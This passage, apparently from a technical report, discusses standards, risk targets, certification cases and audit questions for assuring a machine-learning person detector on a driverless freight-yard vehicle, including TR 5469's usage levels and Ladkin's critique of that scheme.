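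| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition, 2023; voluntary | A safety case and independent assessment | The case must deal with unknowns and use field data to check its assumptions |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance | Second issue, 2024; not binding. Formal specifications proposed in November 2025 | "Learning assurance" for data, training and verification | Applicants give quantified limits on how much worse a model may do on new data |
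| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 (aviation) | Joint draft in 2025; voluntary | A development process for aircraft products that contain machine learning | Process evidence for data and model, within a defined operating domain |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | Binding for type approval | An audit of safety management, tests and reporting in use | The manufacturer sets a limit for the remaining risk |
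| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Binding in countries that apply it | An audit and tests of the whole system | The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable |
| EU machinery rules | Binding; Regulation 2023/1230 replaces Directive 2006/42/EC in January 2027 | A conformity assessment, by an outside body for some learned safety components | No specific method |

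Voluntary standards can still matter a great deal, because customers may demand them and authorities may accept them as evidence. In 2025, UN members were drafting a broader regulation, built around a safety case, for automated driving systems.

A vehicle that never leaves a freight yard normally falls under the rules for machinery rather than those for cars. TÜV SÜD and Accenture (2026) name ISO 3691-4 as the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, and note that many industrial countries require certification against such standards before a plant may start operating. The new machinery regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a network frozen before delivery, so the yard's developers should settle the question with an assessment body early.

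None of the documents in the table gives developers a general rule for inferring the result on an untested image from the result on a tested one. ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing the problem. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Testing known situations cannot address the unknown hazardous ones, so developers have to explore further and estimate how much risk remains.

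Developers must also justify how much risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four common principles:

- The new system is at least as good as the existing one.
- Its benefits outweigh the risks it introduces.
- The developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.
- The system adds only negligibly to the lowest natural death rate in the population.

The developers then break the overall limit down into validation targets for classes of situations. Suppose the yard's developers give a fifth of their limit of 10^-7 to people crouching under floodlights. The network may then miss

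0.2 × 10^-7 / 0.001 = 2 × 10^-5

of these people, or one in 50,000. Confirming this takes 150,000 encounters of this kind without a miss. If daylight encounters, 90 per cent of the total, receive half the limit, confirming their target takes 54 million encounters. Setting a separate target for each group therefore makes the total amount of testing larger.

The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles suggests, as guidance, that manufacturers consider a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data. Demonstrating this through test driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers have to combine tests with other arguments.

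ISO/PAS 8800 leaves similar choices to the developer. Its draft text, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the evidence needed to support an assurance argument for the system's overall safety. Chen and colleagues describe a life cycle in which developers identify AI-specific hazards, check the quality and coverage of their data, and monitor the system in use.

Developers will be able to claim that they meet the requirements of TS 22440, so it will have more influence in industry than the report it follows. According to Germany's standards institute DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI used as a development tool. Developers are meant to apply it together with existing functional safety standards. Serbia's standards institute lists Part 3, a collection of examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed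 on 11 April 2026. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, also says the series is still in development.

Railway standards are more restrictive. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European railway software standard, proposes to recognise the potential of machine learning only in areas that are not safety-critical, so it would not cover the freight-train obstacle detector that Peleska and colleagues designed. The Bureau of Indian Standards report notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

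### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 offers an example of a scheme for deciding how to treat an AI component. Its first axis is what the component does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | The network triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network warns a technician about a dirty lens |
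| B1 | Used only in development, to create a function that can decide automatically | A learning program produces a fixed table of braking distances |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A network suggests scenes for testing |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network slows the vehicle early, so the laser scanner has to stop it less often |
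| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | A network counts trailers for the office |

The second axis is how far known methods can show that the technology has the required properties. In Class I, developers can use existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers technology for which no adequate methods are known. One component can contain technology from several classes. The C++ libraries that run the yard's network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

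Under the scheme, developers apply the existing standards to Class I. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they have to work out an appropriate set of requirements for each use. The scheme has no solution for Class III at these levels. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class. The scheme limits components that keep learning during use to level D.

The class depends on whether the available evidence can achieve the required risk reduction, so an assessor cannot determine it from the type of network alone. The report explains that the effectiveness of additional methods varies with the application and usage level. In the original design, the network works at level A1 and has to help meet a target of one miss in ten million. No method described so far can show this without an enormous test or an unproven assumption about the lidar, so Class III is the right choice. In the slower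 design, the same network works at level C and nobody's safety depends on it, so the developers can plausibly argue for Class II.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 relies on a description of AI that leaves out an important group of safety-related systems. In the wording he quotes, an AI system consists of a model, which represents knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce outputs such as predictions. He compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. The algorithm has no safety role and resembles an ordinary software library.

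NASA modified an F-15 fighter so that a neural network could help the pilot keep control after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. In Ladkin's account of such adaptive control systems, the controller turns sensor data about the aircraft and its surroundings into commands for the control surfaces. These commands change the aircraft's motion, which changes what the sensors measure next. The controller contains a neural network rather than consulting an oracle, and it produces commands instead of predictions, so its errors can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the report does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

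Part of this criticism does not apply to the published edition. It describes a model and its parameters, whereas the passage Ladkin quotes describes an algorithm and a model, probably because he worked from a draft. A network and its weights fit the published description whether the output is a label or a command. But according to a note in the published report, its diagram of an AI system leaves out feedback loops, and the classification table allows controllers that learn in use only at level D. Ladkin's main conclusion therefore holds for a controller that adapts in flight.

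The yard's detector fits the report's description much better. Its weights are fixed, it reports positions, and separate code decides when to brake. But braking changes the images the camera captures next. Tests on recorded images cannot reproduce this feedback, so the developers also need tests in which the vehicle responds to the network's output.

### What assessors have certified so far

Web and news searches for certified person detection in industry found one case similar to the yard vehicle. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech company's camera sensor meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. The sensor analyses video with a neural network to detect people in a critical zone around a machine. It can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator.

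If the certificate covers the network's detection of people, that detection is a learned perception function approved for safety. But the announcement does not name the certifier, the permitted conditions or the share of people the sensor may miss. It also doesn't say whether the assessors evaluated the network's errors or mainly the hardware and development process. SIL 1 is also one level below the yard vehicle's target. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is more cautious, writing in a white paper on the same task that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments.

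Several other certificates have a narrower scope than their headlines might suggest:

- LUIS, a German camera maker, had its EDGE AI camera for work machines certified on 27 March 2025 under the test principles GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71. The announcement presents the camera as an assistance system. For a related model, LUIS describes a camera that warns the driver, and mentions intervening in acceleration and braking only as an aim.
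- SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026) announces the first semiconductor product certified under ISO/PAS 8800. The product encrypts and authenticates data sent over Ethernet, so the certificate does not concern recognition of any kind.
- TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800 in August. It covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, rather than a finished perception system.

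The searches did not cover approvals for road vehicles or aircraft. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021 under UN Regulation 157, initially for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. The approval covers the whole driving system, including its several kinds of sensor, and does not certify any individual network.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for an ultrasonic sensor states the safety function precisely. The sensor detects people, body parts or hazardous objects "larger than the device's detection capability" in a protective zone, and puts the machine into a safe state or keeps it there. The certificate also gives the SIL and the date of the next audit. A buyer of a learned detector should expect at least this much detail, plus the network's version and the conditions under which the assessors tested it.

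### Questions that expose a weak case

Auditors are still working out how to examine such systems. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* describes an audit catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA began developing with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019 and has since used on several AI systems in production. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* reports that Germany's TÜV organisations are testing a joint certification scheme with pilot customers and plan to introduce it at the end of 2026. The questions below address the weaknesses most likely to undermine a safety case like the yard vehicle's.

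1. What does one failure in the stated rate consist of? If the developers count images or frames, they still have to work out how often the vehicle misses a whole encounter.
2. How did the test encounters get into the sample? "We used all the good recordings" means that someone removed rain, glare or dirty lenses.
3. Who had access to the test images before the final test? If developers chose the best of twenty networks by its score on those images, the score is too optimistic.
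4. Which numbers did the developers multiply, and what shows that the failures are independent? A difference in sensor type is a reason to investigate, but not a measurement.
5. Where is the evidence against the claim? If the file contains none, the developers may not have looked for any.
6. Is the tested network identical to the installed one? The answer should include the rounding of the weights, the image compression and the threshold for reporting a person.
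7. How does the vehicle notice that it has left its operational design domain, and can it still stop safely? A written ban on dense fog protects nobody if the vehicle keeps driving when fog arrives.
8. What result would make the developers withdraw the vehicle? They should name a number or an event before seeing data from use.

Outside test results may not answer all of these questions. TÜV SÜD recognises statistical evidence from the test company QuantPi, whose method needs no access to a network's parameters or training data. The method can therefore be used on any model, and it can give a sound estimate for the sampled conditions. But without the training data, an outside tester cannot check whether near-copies of the test images were used in training. The assessor has to get that information from the developers.

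### What to repeat after a change

A certificate applies to a particular product, and manufacturers have to report changes to that product. TÜV IT, for example, reminds the manufacturer of a conventional safety sensor that it must inform the certifying body of even small modifications. Simply rerunning a network's training program can be a large modification. Ladkin mentions research that found a network's decisions can depend on the order of its training data, so training on the same images in a different order may produce different missed detections.

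| Change | What remains usable | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Hazard analysis, requirements and suitable recordings | Proofs, the full test suite, a new search for failures, the random test, and the analysis of joint failures with the lidar |
| Rounding the weights or changing the computer | The same, plus tests of the old version for comparison | Proofs for the installed version, a comparison on recorded encounters, and timing tests |
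| Replacing or moving the camera | Hazard analysis and most requirements | Recordings with the new camera, then the tests and proofs that used the old images |
| Moving to another yard or starting night work | Proofs about the existing images | Hazard analysis, operational design domain, operational profile, and random tests in the new conditions |
| Carrying heavier loads or changing the tyres | Tests of single images | Braking tests, stopping distances, and the number of frames the network may miss |

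After retraining, developers can sometimes reuse part of an earlier proof, but the count of encounters without a miss restarts from zero. Recordings used to correct the network are unsuitable for the final test.

The Bureau of Indian Standards report warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what testers examined. The yard's developers could collect images every day but release a new network only twice a year, after repeating the full set of tests. Between releases, the vehicle would keep the assessed version. If someone discovered a dangerous weakness, the operator could lower the speed limit or stop night work without waiting for a new network.

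The operator might make changes without involving the developers, such as buying grey rain jackets, repainting the trailers or letting a contractor repair them at night. The safety case should name the person in the yard who reports such changes, and list the ones that require the vehicle to stop until the developers have checked their effect.
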